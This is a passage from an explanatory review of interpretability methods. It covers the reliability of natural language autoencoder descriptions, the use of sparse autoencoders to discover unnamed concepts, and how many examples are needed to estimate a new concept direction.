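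A language model that saw only the descriptions from the four published NLAs still correctly answered 79–86% of classification questions about the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that true claims recur more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description carries enough information to recreate the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs that started from plausible descriptions with NLAs that started from deliberately implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs.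 According to Lek and colleagues' summary, the reconstructions were about equally accurate even though the descriptions differed in plausibility.

Longer training doesn't solve this. In Lek and colleagues' NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in theirs. Lek and colleagues reduced the increase by training the second model to use the description to remove noise from an activation. This rewards descriptions for including information that a single best guess leaves out.

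In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly rewarded true claims about the text. This made the descriptions more accurate when done briefly at the end of training, but vague when done throughout. They also found that some useful information, such as the period in which a book was written, appeared less often as training went on, perhaps because it contributed little to the reconstruction.

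An open vocabulary therefore removes the need to choose the nearest entry on a list, but it can replace a wrong label with an invented description, which may be more convincing because it is more specific. An NLA shares one advantage with an inventory, which is that a developer can compare the residual left by the rebuilt activation with the usual residual. But the experiment with implausible starting points shows that a description can be false even when the residual is small.

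The safest way to use free text to extend an inventory is to have it suggest names for concepts. A developer could describe several dozen unmatched inputs, keep the themes that recur, and test each one on fresh inputs. The developer could also test a description by editing it. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, which suggests the description had captured something the model used.

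### Discovering a concept and then using it

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar division of labour. When researchers name a concept beforehand, simple methods have often beaten SAEs at detecting it in text or steering a model towards it. For example, in a study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers on SAE features did no better than classifiers on the original activations. SAEs have done better when the task is to find the concept, such as finding out which topics make people click on a headline.

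A researcher can check a discovered concept without the SAE. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label headlines for that topic and count the clicks. A feature that misses half of the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still lead the researcher to the right idea. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts more important, and that SAEs may yet improve at them.

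They use "unknown" to describe a concept that the researcher couldn't have named in advance. The SAE still needs a feature that responds to the concept, so their argument doesn't cover concepts missing from the SAE's training data. For those, the developer needs a second SAE or a combination of existing features, like the combination that detected tench.

This suggests using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to find how inputs that match no known concept differ from familiar ones, then labelling examples of the new concept and training a concept vector on the original activations. The SAE's errors would then affect the search for new concepts but not the scores that readers later see.

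### When there is only one example

All these methods need many examples. The second SAE needed hundreds of millions of tokens, and Concept Excavation skips groups of examples that are too small to produce useful labels. A single unfamiliar input is rarely enough to define a concept, because nothing in its activation separates the new concept from everything else peculiar to that input.

Suppose an activation contains a part of length 1 from the new concept and a part of length 2, at right angles to it, from other unexplained content. The direction estimated from one example then has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the true concept. If the other content varies independently between examples, averaging gradually cancels it, and the similarity rises to 0.85 with ten examples and 0.94 with thirty. Content that appears in every example, such as a black sky behind every spacesuit, does not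 cancel. Removing it requires pictures of black skies without spacesuits, or of spacesuits indoors.

Luo and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many examples are needed with real pictures. Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP activations to separate the harder benchmark pictures from ordinary ones, one category at a time. Accuracy was 60% with one example of each kind (guessing gives 50%), 82% with ten and 87% with thirty. Each category mixes dozens of concepts, so a single concept might need fewer examples.

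A person who recognises the one unfamiliar object can often find a few dozen more pictures of it with a search engine, as Kim and colleagues did for some of their concepts. If nobody recognises it, the system can store its activation and compare it with those of later unmatched inputs, but it cannot add a reliable new entry until similar inputs arrive.
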